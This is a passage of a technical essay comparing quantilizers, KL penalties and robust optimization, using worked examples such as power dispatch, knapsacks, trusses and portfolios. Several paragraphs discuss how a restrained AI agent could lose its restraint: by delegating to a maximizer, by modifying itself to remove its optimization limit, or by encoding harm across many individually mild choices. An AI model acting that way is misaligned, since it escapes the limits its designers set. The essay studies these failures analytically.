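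If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base distribution is unsafe. An agent that departs from it must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The first action could carry an enormous hidden harm, and the second a hidden benefit that offsets it in the demonstrators' average. The agent would then cause more of the harm and get less of the benefit, with disastrous results.

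Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilization gives useful guarantees only when the hidden reward is bounded above, although in the accompanying experiments quantilizers also beat maximizers on tasks without such a bound. Power grid dispatch may come close to meeting this condition if the budget already counts most of the benefits. A general-purpose agent probably doesn't meet it, because its everyday actions can have large unrecorded benefits and harms.

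### The same guarantee at very different prices

A 0.1-quantilizer's limit on harm is always 10k, but its C depends on how the stated values of the base actions are spread out. Three invented base distributions show how much the spread affects C.

| Stated values of the base actions | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Standard normal, a million options | about 4.86 | 1.755 | about 3.1 |
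| One action in a million succeeds (value 1), the rest fail (value 0) | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

In the uniform case, the top tenth runs from 0.9 to 1 and averages 0.95. In the normal case, it starts at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and averages 1.755, while the best of a million draws averages about 4.86. Taking the best of ten draws is an easy approximation to quantilizing with the same limit on harm, and it averages 1.54 in the normal case. In the third case, the action that works might be one drug compound among a million candidates. The quantilizer raises the chance of success tenfold over the base distribution, to 1 in 100,000.

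Quantilizing loses little performance when the base distribution reflects people who already often make decisions nearly as good as the best. The previous section found a similar condition for robustness, which loses little near a smooth peak, but that condition concerns the neighbourhood of the best decision, not how often people make good ones. The Google DeepMind researchers' prediction of a significant performance loss would be wrong for the uniform case and right for the drug search.

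C also depends on how good the maximizer is. In the normal case, the best of a thousand options averages 3.24 and the best of a billion about 6.1, while the quantilizer's average stays at 1.755. With q fixed, C grows from about 1.5 to 4.3 as the search gets larger. Measuring C with a weak optimizer will therefore understate the loss for a strong one.

Percentages can mislead here when they depend on the choice of zero point. In the normal case the quantilizer gets 36 percent of the maximum, but adding 100 to every value, which changes no decision, raises that to 97 percent (101.755 out of 104.86). Likewise, the robust schedule's premium is 1.6 percent of the generating cost but 8 percent of the amount left over from the budget. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement over the base average that the quantilizer achieves, which doesn't depend on the zero point or the units.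 It is 90 percent in the uniform case, 36 percent in the normal case and less than a thousandth of a percent in the drug search.

### Choosing q from the expected harm

So far q has been 0.1 for no particular reason. If the designer knows k, and hidden rewards are never positive, there is a best value. In the uniform case, a quantilizer has a stated value of 1 − q/2 and an expected harm of at most k/q, so it guarantees

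G(q) = 1 − q/2 − k/q.

Setting the derivative, −1/2 + k/q², to zero gives q = √(2k). When k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.90.

| q | Stated value | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

A designer who sets q to 0.01 by hand gets a higher stated score than at 0.1 but guarantees no more than plain imitation would. The designer can't see this from the stated score, which rises whenever q falls, so anyone who tunes q by watching the score will drift towards maximizing.

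At the best q, C is √(k/2), which vanishes as k approaches zero. If k were 0.00005, the best q would be 0.01 and C would be 0.005. A designer who left q at 0.1 would still lose 0.05, ten times as much as necessary. The C measured for a quantilizer with a hand-set q therefore reflects the designer's choice as much as it reflects quantilization.

The same calculation works for other distributions. Adding an action to the pool raises the guaranteed value as long as the action's stated value is above that guarantee, so the best pool ends where the two are equal. In the uniform case, both are 0.9. For normal values and a k of 0.005 standard deviations, the cutoff is about 2.19, which makes q about 0.014 and the stated value of the pool about 2.54. C is then 2.3, which is lower than at q = 0.1 but still large. C falls slowly as k shrinks. The best pool narrows to the top one in a million actions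 only when k falls to about 0.0000002.

In the drug search, no q gives a positive guarantee unless k is below one millionth of the value of success, because the base distribution succeeds once in a million tries and quantilizing can multiply the worst-case harm by as much as it multiplies the chance of success. If the base distribution does more expected harm than good, the quantilizer might too, whatever the value of q.

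All this requires an estimate of k, which has to come from records of what happened after ordinary actions. The company can estimate k by comparing its dispatchers' budgeted costs with its later repair bills, even if it doesn't know which schedules caused the damage. Rare disasters make k harder to estimate. After 1,000 schedules without a blackout, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of one is below about 0.3 percent per schedule. If a blackout costs $1 million, k could be as high as 3, and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 92 − 30 = 62, which is less than the 67 from imitation. After 100,000 schedules without a blackout, the highest plausible k is 0.03 and the guarantee rises to 91.7.

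So data can reduce the cost of quantilization too, but only if they are about harm. After a clean record of n schedules, the highest plausible k is proportional to 1/n. In the uniform case, C then falls in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n rate for a shrinking divergence ball around the observed demand.

### What a satisficer's threshold controls

Accepting any schedule that scores at least 90 limits C, but it doesn't limit the satisficer's expected harm, no matter how good the dispatchers' record is. The satisficer might pick a schedule that no dispatcher would ever have used.

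Taylor's bound can still hold for a program that uses a threshold. If 100 of the dispatchers' 1,000 schedules score at least 90 and the program draws one of those 100 at random, it is a 0.1-quantilizer and the bound applies. The protection comes from the random draw and the choice of base distribution.

Even then, it matters whether the designer fixes the threshold or q. Suppose a program draws at random from all base actions that score within 10 percent of the maximum. In the uniform case, this is again a 0.1-quantilizer. With a million options whose scores are normally distributed, the cutoff is about 4.37 and only around six options pass, so the harm could be roughly 160,000 times the base level. A threshold near the maximum therefore keeps C small, but the harm depends on how the scores are distributed. If the designer fixes q instead, the harm is limited and C depends on the distribution.

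Losses in studies of light robustness are modest, perhaps likewise because the planner set them in advance. A designer who needs to keep unmodelled harm below a given limit can't assume that accepting the same loss will be enough.

### Repeated decisions

The limit on harm weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one decision after another. Each choice can be 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of five choices can be 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely.

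Suppose the turbine can be run hard for a single day but cracks after five such days in a row. The dispatchers run it hard on one day in ten, with each day independent of the others, so any given five days have a 1 in 100,000 chance of cracking it. If the schedules that run it hard are the cheapest tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses one every day and cracks the turbine in the first week. If each hard day instead did a fixed amount of wear, the total wear would be at most ten times the dispatchers' total, and the guarantee would still hold for daily quantilizing.

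Taylor gives a more extreme example of harm that depends on the whole sequence of choices. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as software. The trading program could write dangerous software this way without ever making a choice more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution.

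To rule this out, the designer can cap the probability of any complete plan at 10 times its base probability. One way is to quantilize each step more gently, which for five steps means setting q to 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63, at each step. The other way is to rank complete plans and draw from the top tenth. If the values of the steps are independent, standard normal and additive, the expected gains over the base distribution are as follows.

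| Number of steps | q = 0.1 at every step | Whole plans, q = 0.1 | Gentler q at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 175.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Greatest increase in a plan's probability | 10 per step, multiplied together | 10 | 10 |

Ranking whole plans does better because a plan can include an ordinary step and still be excellent overall. The sum of five independent values has a standard deviation of √5, so the top tenth of plans averages 1.755 × √5, or about 3.9. But this gain grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the unrestricted gain grows in proportion to it. Under the same limit on harm, the agent therefore loses a larger share of the achievable gain the longer it works. A C measured on single decisions won't apply to an agent that makes hundreds of them.

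Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, developed an intermediate approach, called quantilal control, for problems in which the agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state can carry a hidden penalty, these penalties add up over time, and a reference policy replaces the base distribution. The worst-case penalty then depends on the largest ratio between the time the agent spends in any state and the time the reference policy would spend there. If the state records how many hard days in a row the turbine has had, quantilal control discourages a fifth, because the dispatchers almost never get that far. The guarantee doesn't cover the crack if the state leaves out that count.

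Finding a quantilal policy is not much harder in principle than ordinary optimization. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that one can be computed exactly in polynomial time when future rewards shrink by a constant factor per step. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the problem includes a list of every state, and that list would be impossibly long for an agent in the open world. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page for an online forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

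### Handing the decision to a maximizer

An agent can also lose its restraint by delegating its work. A satisficer might well build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this, because maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize and the base distribution may make delegating to a maximizer very unlikely.

That defence depends on what people ordinarily do, and dispatchers might already use optimization software. If 1 percent of the base actions consist of handing the schedule to a powerful maximizer, and those actions rank at the top, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one of them 10 percent of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer always does. The theorem still holds, but k has to include whatever harm the maximizer would do, and the company's past records may not show that harm if the software has improved since.

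Nothing specifically makes a quantilizer keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds a successor. It ranks actions by how much they raise the stated objective, and removing the limit on its optimization usually raises it. The designer can try to exclude such actions from the base distribution, but this also excludes useful ones, such as writing better scheduling software.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

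Developers often restrain AI systems with a penalty instead of a cutoff. For example, reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model, as Marklund and colleagues note. They begin their 2026 analysis of this kind of restraint by explaining why an agent would need it.

For a very capable maximizer to stay above a safety threshold, its stated objective must contain enough information about the designer's preferences. A lower bound on that information is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes. For example,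 suppose outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the term for maximizing an arbitrary objective is 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least about 4 million bits.

The theorem unrealistically assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that a group may be about as hard to attain as a single outcome. This is the weakest step, because a broad group such as "the grid runs much as it did last year" seems easy to attain. If preferences generalize across groups that broad, far less information is required.

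For the restrained agent, they choose a distribution P over policies to maximize

λE_P[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is the reference distribution, here covering the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(λU), so higher-scoring policies become gradually more likely.

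Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If the reference policies sometimes differ in true value, then some stated objective and some λ above zero let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can communicate. The proof shows only that such a pair exists, so a designer who already has an objective can't use it to find the right λ or to check that any λ would help.

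The normal example shows how this penalty differs from quantilizing. With λ at 1.755, the agent has the same average score as the 0.1-quantilizer, 1.755, and so the same C. Its KL divergence from the reference is smaller, at 1.54 against 2.30. But it makes an option with a score of 4.86 about 1,080 times as likely as under the reference, while the quantilizer makes no option more than 10 times as likely. If the hidden harm is concentrated in the most extreme options, two methods with the same C can differ greatly in how well they protect against it.

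The KL penalty also solves a robust problem, but one with a narrower set of hidden harms. It guards against every harm h for which the reference average of e^(λh) stays below a fixed limit. If that limit is 2 and λ is again 1.755, an action that the reference takes once in a million times can carry a hidden harm of only about 8 standard deviations of the stated score. Under Taylor's condition with k at 0.005, the same action could carry a hidden harm of 5,000. A KL penalty may therefore be enough when hidden harms are at most a few times larger than ordinary differences in score, but its guarantee doesn't cover the kind of rare catastrophe that motivated quantilizers.

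Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraint also limits what an AI system can achieve, and they describe reducing risk without that loss as an open problem. As one possible solution, they suggest that the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it works, by asking questions and receiving feedback. If this improved a quantilizer's stated objective, k would fall, and the designer could then choose a smaller q and recover some of the lost performance.

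## Trials that price robustness under the assumed model

The price of robustness depends on the problem, so no theorem gives a typical value. The best-known measurements come from Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*, which tested one method on three problems.

### A budget for bad luck

Take a single constraint, such as a limit b on the total weight of a load. The load may include n items, and x_i is the quantity of item i. The planner has an estimate a_i of each item's weight, which may be wrong by up to d_i in either direction. The planner picks a budget Γ (gamma) between 0 and n and requires

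Σ a_i x_i + (the sum of the Γ largest values of d_i|x_i|) ≤ b.

Five crates with estimated weights of 18 kg, each possibly 2 kg heavier, count as 90 kg when Γ is 0, 94 kg when Γ is 2 and 100 kg when Γ is 5. Setting Γ to n gives full protection, because the load then stays within the limit even if every item is as heavy as it could be. Goerigk and Schöbel point out that a smaller Γ is still strict robustness, but over a smaller uncertainty set.

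If more than Γ items turn out heavy, the load may still be fine, because other items may turn out light. Bertsimas and Sim prove that when the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). They also give a sharper bound, which is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So Γ sets both the room the planner has to leave and the risk that remains. The sharper bound gives these budgets for a risk of at most 1 percent:

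| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ needed | Share of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 27 | 13.1 | 48% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The share falls because independent errors partly cancel. The worst possible total error grows in proportion to n, but the typical total error grows only in proportion to √n. With five coefficients, the errors cancel too little to help, since all five can go wrong together one time in 32.

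### Three prices for one method

In the knapsack trial, a program chooses from 200 items to fill a container that holds 4,000 units of weight. Each true weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10 percent. Full protection lowers the value of the load by 5.5 percent. A budget of about 37 lowers it by 1.54 percent and keeps the chance of overloading the container to at most 0.57 percent.

Those 37 errors add up to about 105 units, or 2.6 percent of the capacity. The program frees that space by leaving out the items with the least value for their weight, so the total value falls by less than 2.6 percent. Full protection has the same effect as shrinking the container by 9 percent, and the value again falls by a smaller percentage. Both figures measure C, because the items' values are certain and only their weights are in doubt.

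The portfolio trial uses 150 imaginary stocks with expected returns between 1.15 and 1.20 (a return of 1.20 turns $100 into $120). Stocks with higher expected returns are riskier. With no protection, the program puts all the money into the stock with the highest expected return, and the worst simulated return is 0.911. At a Γ of 15, it spreads the money out, which lowers the expected return from 1.200 to 1.172 but raises the worst simulated return to 1.121.

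C is 0.028 here, which is 2.3 percent of the final sum but 14 percent of the profit. It is also slightly more than the 0.025 that the maximizer gained over an equal split among all 150 stocks, which has an expected return of about 1.175. Many investors would accept this lower expected return to avoid a possible 9 percent loss.

The simulation also draws returns around the same expected values that the program used, so on average the stated objective is exactly right and N is −0.028. A trial built this way cannot show the optimizer's curse or any gain in the average from caution. Detecting either requires tests on real held-out data.

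The third problem, PILOT4, is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of mostly real-world test problems. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of up to 2 percent in the coefficients that looked like measurements. Strong protection worsened the objective value by about 7 percent, and accepting a small risk of violating a constraint recovered little of that loss. They attributed this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 28 in any constraint. As the table shows, allowing a 1 percent risk in a constraint with 27 uncertain coefficients still requires about half of full protection.

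### When errors move together

Robustness has a lower price when errors tend to cancel out, which depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that a badly calibrated scale made every weight in the knapsack trial wrong by the same percentage, with any value from −10 to +10 equally likely. The reserve of 105 units would cover a shared error of up to about 2.7 percent, so the chance of overloading the container would be about 37 percent, rather than the 0.57 percent the planner had counted on.

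Weak correlation also does damage. If n errors have the same variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance

n s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 200 errors and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about 11 times what it would be under independence. The average of the 200 errors therefore varies about as much as the average of 18 independent ones. Adding more items eventually stops helping, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out.

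Correlations like this are common outside simulations. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, describes emergency dispatchers during a severe storm who don't know which roads have flooded but expect delays on all the shortest routes. Sturt still starts from a budget uncertainty set for the delays, then removes the scenarios that conflict with the dispatchers' beliefs, here those in which some route is still quick. This improves the guarantee, but it requires someone to know that the delays are linked.

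Another common method replaces the budget with a margin of Ω standard deviations. For normally distributed errors, the chance of violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), so a margin of 5.24 standard deviations limits it to about one in a million. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) allows this method only where there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random and very large ones are rare. Without such reasons, a planner has to guard against the worst case over a range, which has a higher price of robustness.

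### Small errors that ruin a solution

The robust solutions discussed so far protect against errors of several percent, but far smaller errors can ruin an optimized solution. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems. They treated a coefficient as uncertain if it appeared in an inequality and was not a simple fraction, reasonably guessing that a number like −8.598819 describes a physical process that nobody has measured to seven digits. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent and checked whether the original optimal solution still met its constraints.

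In 13 of the 90 problems, some constraint failed by more than 50 percent of its required value. In 6 of those 13, the violation was over 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent (Nemirovski 2012, *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*).

Nemirovski prints one of PILOT4's constraints in full, along with the optimal values of its variables, so we can see what goes wrong. One term adds 104,958, seven others subtract a total of 104,935, and the difference has to be at least 23.4. All seven subtracted terms have uncertain coefficients. If each coefficient is 0.1 percent larger than its estimate, the left side falls by 105, about 450 percent of the required 23.4. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper attributes the 450 percent to changes of 0.01 percent, but the arithmetic requires 0.1.) Random errors are little better, because one of the seven terms makes up about half the subtracted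 total and the other terms' errors can't cancel much of its error. With independent errors of up to 0.1 percent, the shortfall exceeded 150 percent of the required amount 18 percent of the time.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions for the fragile problems, and protecting against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Bertsimas and Sim found a loss of 7 percent for PILOT4, but they protected against errors 20 times as large, so the two results are compatible. A price of robustness is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the errors it covers, and in both studies the researchers chose that size.

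Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved the fragile problems twice, once against the worst combination of errors and once with the smaller margin needed for random errors. The results were close, so random errors cancelling out doesn't explain the low price of robustness. There must have been sturdier solutions near the fragile ones that scored almost as well. Nothing in the original program favored them, because it treated every digit as exact.

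Their antenna example shows that a robust design close to the optimum isn't always available. The task is to combine 40 rings into an antenna with a nearly uniform signal, between 0.9 and 1, in the wanted directions and as little signal as possible elsewhere. In theory, the best design sends at most 0.018 in the unwanted directions. But when each ring's setting was off by up to 0.1 percent, the unwanted signal ranged from 97 to 536 across 100 simulated antennas. The optimizer must have chosen enormous settings that almost exactly cancelled one another, as with the two large sums in PILOT4.

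On paper, a design protected against random errors has an unwanted signal of 0.065, and one protected against the worst combination of errors has 0.110. These are 3.6 and 6 times the nominal figure, far more than a 1 percent increase, though still small next to the wanted signal of almost 1. Both designs stay close to their paper figures in the simulations, so the protection is worth the increase. The 40 independent errors partly cancel, and here that matters, because allowing for it roughly halves the increase over the nominal figure, from 0.092 to 0.047.

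### Winning back the premium by deciding later

In each of these problems, the whole decision had to be fixed before the true data were known. Chemical engineers usually have more freedom. They have to choose the size of a plant in advance, but its operators can adjust the heating and flows afterwards.

In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues priced robustness for a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The load could vary from 60 to 120 percent of its nominal value, and the feed composition and the mixture's exact behavior were also uncertain. The column had to meet its purity and capacity limits in all 28 combinations of these conditions that they tested.

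They defined the price of robustness as the extra operating cost when conditions turn out to be nominal and the operators have adjusted to them. This price was zero for expensive columns. The robust design was larger than nominal conditions required, but the operators could run it as cheaply as a column built for those conditions alone. The price was positive for cheaper columns, because the operators' adjustments could not fully make up for the compromise in the design.

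Adjustment also lowered the minimum cost of building a robust column. The figures below are scaled so that the highest cost among the best nominal designs is 1.

| | Lowest capital cost | Lowest operating cost the design can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal design | 0.339 | 0.902 (nominal conditions only) |
| Robust, operators can adjust | 0.387 | 0.945 |
| Robust, operation fixed in advance | 0.504 | 1.253 |

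The cheapest robust column costs 14 percent more than the cheapest nominal one if operators can adjust it, and 49 percent more if they can't. So even where the price of robustness is zero for operation, a company that would otherwise have built the cheapest column has to pay more for a robust one. The nominal designs did need protection, because when Schwientek and colleagues tried to adjust five of them to each of the 28 combinations, each design fell short of its expected performance in more than half.

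Independent errors contributed nothing to these results, because only three quantities were uncertain and the protection covered their worst combination. The savings came from learning the true conditions in time to respond. The power company can respond in a similar way when demand climbs during the day, but not when a turbine has a crack that none of its instruments detects.

### When the error is a missing term

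The losses from robustness were small, either because independent errors cancelled or because nearly optimal alternatives lay close to the optimum. Neither reason involves hindsight, and neither is guaranteed to hold when the objective omits something.

The assumption that errors cancel fails first. Bertsimas and Sim's bound treats the true value as the estimate plus a symmetric error, whichever items the program picks. But suppose a program picks the 100 items with the highest stated values out of 200, where the true values and the independent errors in the stated values each have a standard deviation of 10. Because of the optimizer's curse, the selected items are overrated by about 5.6 on average, or about 564 in total.

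If the errors were unrelated to the selection, their total would average zero with a standard deviation of 100. A planner who relied on that would set aside about 233 to be 99 percent sure of covering the shortfall. That reserve would almost always be too small, because the optimizer selects on the errors, even though they are still independent of each other. Doubling the number of items doubles the total overrating but increases the reserve by a factor of only 1.4.

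As with the ten equal schedules, this kind of overrating is no reason to choose differently when every estimate is equally noisy. A missing term is worse, because it can favour the same sort of option every time. If running the old turbine hard saves fuel, a program that schedules 200 days will tend to run it hard on all 200, and each day's budget will then omit a cost of the same sign. This resembles the faulty scale more than the independent weights, except that the program's own choices give the errors the same sign.

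Nearly optimal alternatives may well exist, and then C can be small for a mild optimizer too, but choosing among them is difficult. Another of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples illustrates this. A program designs a truss, a framework of thin bars with a fixed total weight, to be as rigid as possible under one given load. Rigidity under other loads does not count toward the objective. Under a different load only 1 percent as large, the optimal truss gives way 17 times as much as it does under the main one.

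Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then had the program allow for small loads in other directions, up to a tenth of the main load. The new truss scored 1.0024 under the main load, 0.24 percent worse than the original. Its worst score over the whole set of loads was 1.003, while the original design's was above 3,360 because the model used to design it had left out the small loads.

But the correction required somebody to name the missing loads. A satisficer given only the main load and accepting any truss that scored 1.0024 or better would also keep C to at most 0.24 percent. However, it might pick either the sturdy truss or the original one, so N could be enormous or zero.

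A quantilizer might do better if it drew from trusses designed by engineers, who routinely brace structures against loads that nobody wrote down. But the 0.24 percent is no guide to that quantilizer's C, because the figure came from a program that searched for the best truss against a list of loads rather than drawing from engineers' designs.

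## Tests of cautious choices on held-out data

To find out whether caution raises the average score, a planner needs data not used to make the decision. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) describes the usual procedure, hold-out validation, in which the planner splits the records in two, makes the choice using one half and scores it on the other. Suppose the power company has 100 days of demand records. It uses the first 50 to pick one reserve level by empirical optimization and another by a robust method, then works out what each would have scored on the last 50. If the robust reserve scores 2 points more on average, caution seems to have raised the average score.

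A lead of 2 could easily be luck. If the daily difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 20, its average over 50 days has a standard error of 2.8. Splitting the data also means that the test measures the value of caution with only half the records. In the earlier reserve example, the best robust adjustment gained 0.81 points with 100 days of records but would gain 3.24 with 50, so a half-and-half test makes caution look four times as valuable as it will be once the company uses all its records.

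Bertsimas and colleagues raise the related problem that empirical optimization is often unstable on small samples and that halving the data makes it more unstable. In their inventory and portfolio experiments, a form of DRO was much more stable than empirical optimization on small and moderate samples, with comparable or better results. On large samples the two performed about equally well.

### What fresh data can reveal

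Let V(x) be the average score that option x would earn on fresh data under the stated objective, and let H(x) = V(x) − U*(x) be its unmodelled harm. Then

N = [V(c) − V(m)] + [H(m) − H(c)].

A held-out test estimates the first bracket. It shows how far a limited sample misled the optimizer, because errors in the first half of the records don't recur in the second. It can't estimate the second bracket, because the company scores both halves with the same budget, so the test misses any difference in damage to the turbine however many days of records it uses.

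The first bracket also depends on where the fresh data come from. A random split tests a decision on the same kind of days used to choose it. Data from a later period also test whether the decision still works when conditions change, in which case Lam's theorem about empirical optimization no longer applies.

### Small changes in the mean, large changes in the variance

Gotoh and colleagues applied DRO to two real data sets in their 2017 paper. The first contains measurements from 569 breast tumours. Logistic regression turns the measurements into a probability that a tumour is malignant, and the reward is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the correct diagnoses. The second contains monthly returns on 10 US industry portfolios. Gotoh and colleagues deliberately limited the investor to 50 months of data for estimating how all ten move together.

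| | Robustness δ | Change in mean reward | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour diagnosis | 0.2 | +1.1% | −33% |
| Tumour diagnosis | 0.4 | about 0 | almost −40% |
| Portfolio | 3 | −0.07% | −42% |

In the portfolio problem, no level of robustness raised the mean, so poor estimates alone don't guarantee a gain.

The loss of 0.07 percent is also a little larger than it sounds. The investor's reward is −exp(−R), where R is the month's return. If R is a fraction, a 0.07 percent loss of reward is equivalent to losing 0.07 percentage points of return each month, or about 0.8 points a year. Investors would notice that loss, though many would accept it to reduce the variance by 42 percent.

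All the figures in the table are bootstrap estimates, but Gotoh and colleagues also ran held-out tests. For the tumours, they fitted the model to 285 patients and scored it on the other 284. The bootstrap was a good guide to which levels of robustness would do well. They chose the portfolios using returns from April 1968 to June 1972 and tested them on three later 50-month periods, the last ending in March 1985. In all three, more robustness made results steadier (lower variance) but also lowered the mean, so N, measured on the mean, was negative each time.

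### Uncertainty sets that are far too large

The same portfolio data show how much damage a customary setting can do. Gotoh and colleagues judged from the bootstrap that a δ between 2 and 5 was reasonable. They then calculated the δ at which the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with a given confidence.

| Confidence level | Equivalent δ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55 |
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 63 |

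Settings of 90 and 99 percent are both more than ten times too high. In the held-out periods, portfolios from the sets with these settings had low variance but gave up substantial expected utility.

A designer who sets q to 0.1 by hand is also picking a round number without reference to the problem. The planner can correct the mistake more easily, because past returns can be used to estimate both the mean and the variance at each δ. To choose q, the designer needs to know k, the average harm of ordinary actions, and past scores contain no information about k.

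Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, found a more extreme mismatch. In their test problem, a buyer chooses among 50 items with uncertain prices to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. They simulated 5,000 price observations at a time, used 80 percent to choose the items and 20 percent to test the choice, and averaged the results over 25 combinations of problem and data. With normally distributed prices, the uncertainty sets that gave a good balance between average and worst-case cost were so small that they contained no training observations. Larger sets eventually raised both costs.

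Kurtz and van Parys call the formal guarantees from these small sets "practically useless", because a robust solution's guarantee covers only the prices inside its set. That is true of the guarantee as stated, but the small sets protect the buyer better than this guarantee implies. In their problem, guarding against a set of size γ is equivalent to adding √γ standard deviations of the total cost to its average. The good sets had a γ of up to about 9, so the margin was up to 3 standard deviations. If prices are normally distributed, the total cost of a chosen basket exceeds its average by more than 3 standard deviations only about once in 740 times.

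The set contains no observations because it has to hold all 50 prices at once. A typical observation's squared distance from the average is about 50, and fewer than one in ten billion would fall within 9. Holding 99 percent of the observations takes a γ of about 76, which means a margin of 8.7 standard deviations on the total cost. That margin is much larger than the buyer needs, because the buyer cares only about the total and the set protects each of the 50 prices.

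This explanation relies on prices being normally distributed. Kurtz and van Parys also simulated heavy-tailed prices with infinite variance, where most prices are low and a few are enormous. Robust optimization then got close to the best worst case, but the buyer paid more on most days for protection against a few extreme ones. The average cost rose significantly, and even the 90th-percentile cost was higher than that of the unprotected solution.

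Their own method, GARO, doesn't require the planner to choose the size of the set. For each possible size, it calculates the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve, then picks the decision that stays closest to those benchmarks across all sizes. GARO generally balanced average and worst-case cost better than the alternatives, though the unprotected solution still had the lowest average cost when prices followed ordinary normal distributions. GARO had a lower average cost than the unprotected solution in a third set of simulations, with prices designed so that cheap items varied most. There, the buyer is especially likely to have underestimated the price of an item that looks cheapest, so the optimizer's curse probably explains at least part of the gain.

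### Settings picked with hindsight

Kurtz and van Parys chose each method's range of settings based on which had the best worst-case results in preliminary experiments. A buyer with a single set of records can't do that as reliably, so the reported results are somewhat better than that buyer should expect.

Hindsight matters more in *Scenario-based Regularization* (Fonseca and Junca, 2025). Fonseca and Junca add a penalty to empirical optimization for decisions whose cost would change sharply if conditions changed slightly, measured at a few selected scenarios. In their first test, a shop orders five products before it knows the demand. They drew 50 training observations, chose 5 or 15 representative ones for the penalty, and scored the orders on 100,000 fresh observations, repeating this 200 times. In the great majority of runs, the penalized orders had both a lower expected cost and a lower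 tail risk, defined as the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes minus the overall average.

In each run, however, they used the penalty strength that gave the lowest expected cost on the fresh observations. A strength of zero is empirical optimization, so under this rule the penalized method could hardly have a higher expected cost. The earlier reserve example shows how much better this kind of choice can make a method look. Always adding 3 as a precaution raised the average loss there from 9 to 18. A planner who could see the test results first would add 3 only when it helped, which would lower the average loss to 4.5.

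The fall in tail risk is better evidence, because Fonseca and Junca didn't select for it directly. A real gain in expected cost is also plausible. For the first product, each missed sale costs the shop 19 and each unsold unit costs it 3. The penalty favours larger orders, because cost is less sensitive to demand when stock is left over, so it pushed the shop towards the cheaper mistake. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's newspaper example, by contrast, DRO pushed the seller towards the more expensive one.

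They also tested portfolios of 23 large US companies on real returns, using bad days from an earlier year as the scenarios in the penalty. In one case, the bad days came from the pandemic year 2020, the training data from 2021 and the test data from 2022. The penalized portfolios had lower cost and lower tail risk than the empirical one. The cost here includes losses on the worst days, with a weight of ten, so a lower cost doesn't mean a higher average return. The best version was competitive with the strongest form of Wasserstein DRO they tried.

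In the other case, the bad days came from 2006, when the market never fell by more than 2 percent in a day, and the test year was 2008. The penalty still improved on empirical optimization, but the listed bad days were too mild for it to match Wasserstein DRO.

Each case has only one test year, and Fonseca and Junca picked years of market stress, when a cautious portfolio helps most. Even so, the results suggest that caution can recover the performance it gives up when conditions change after the planner has collected the data. How much it recovers depends on whether somebody can describe the trouble in advance, as with the truss designers, who had to name the missing loads.

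### When hardly optimizing does as well

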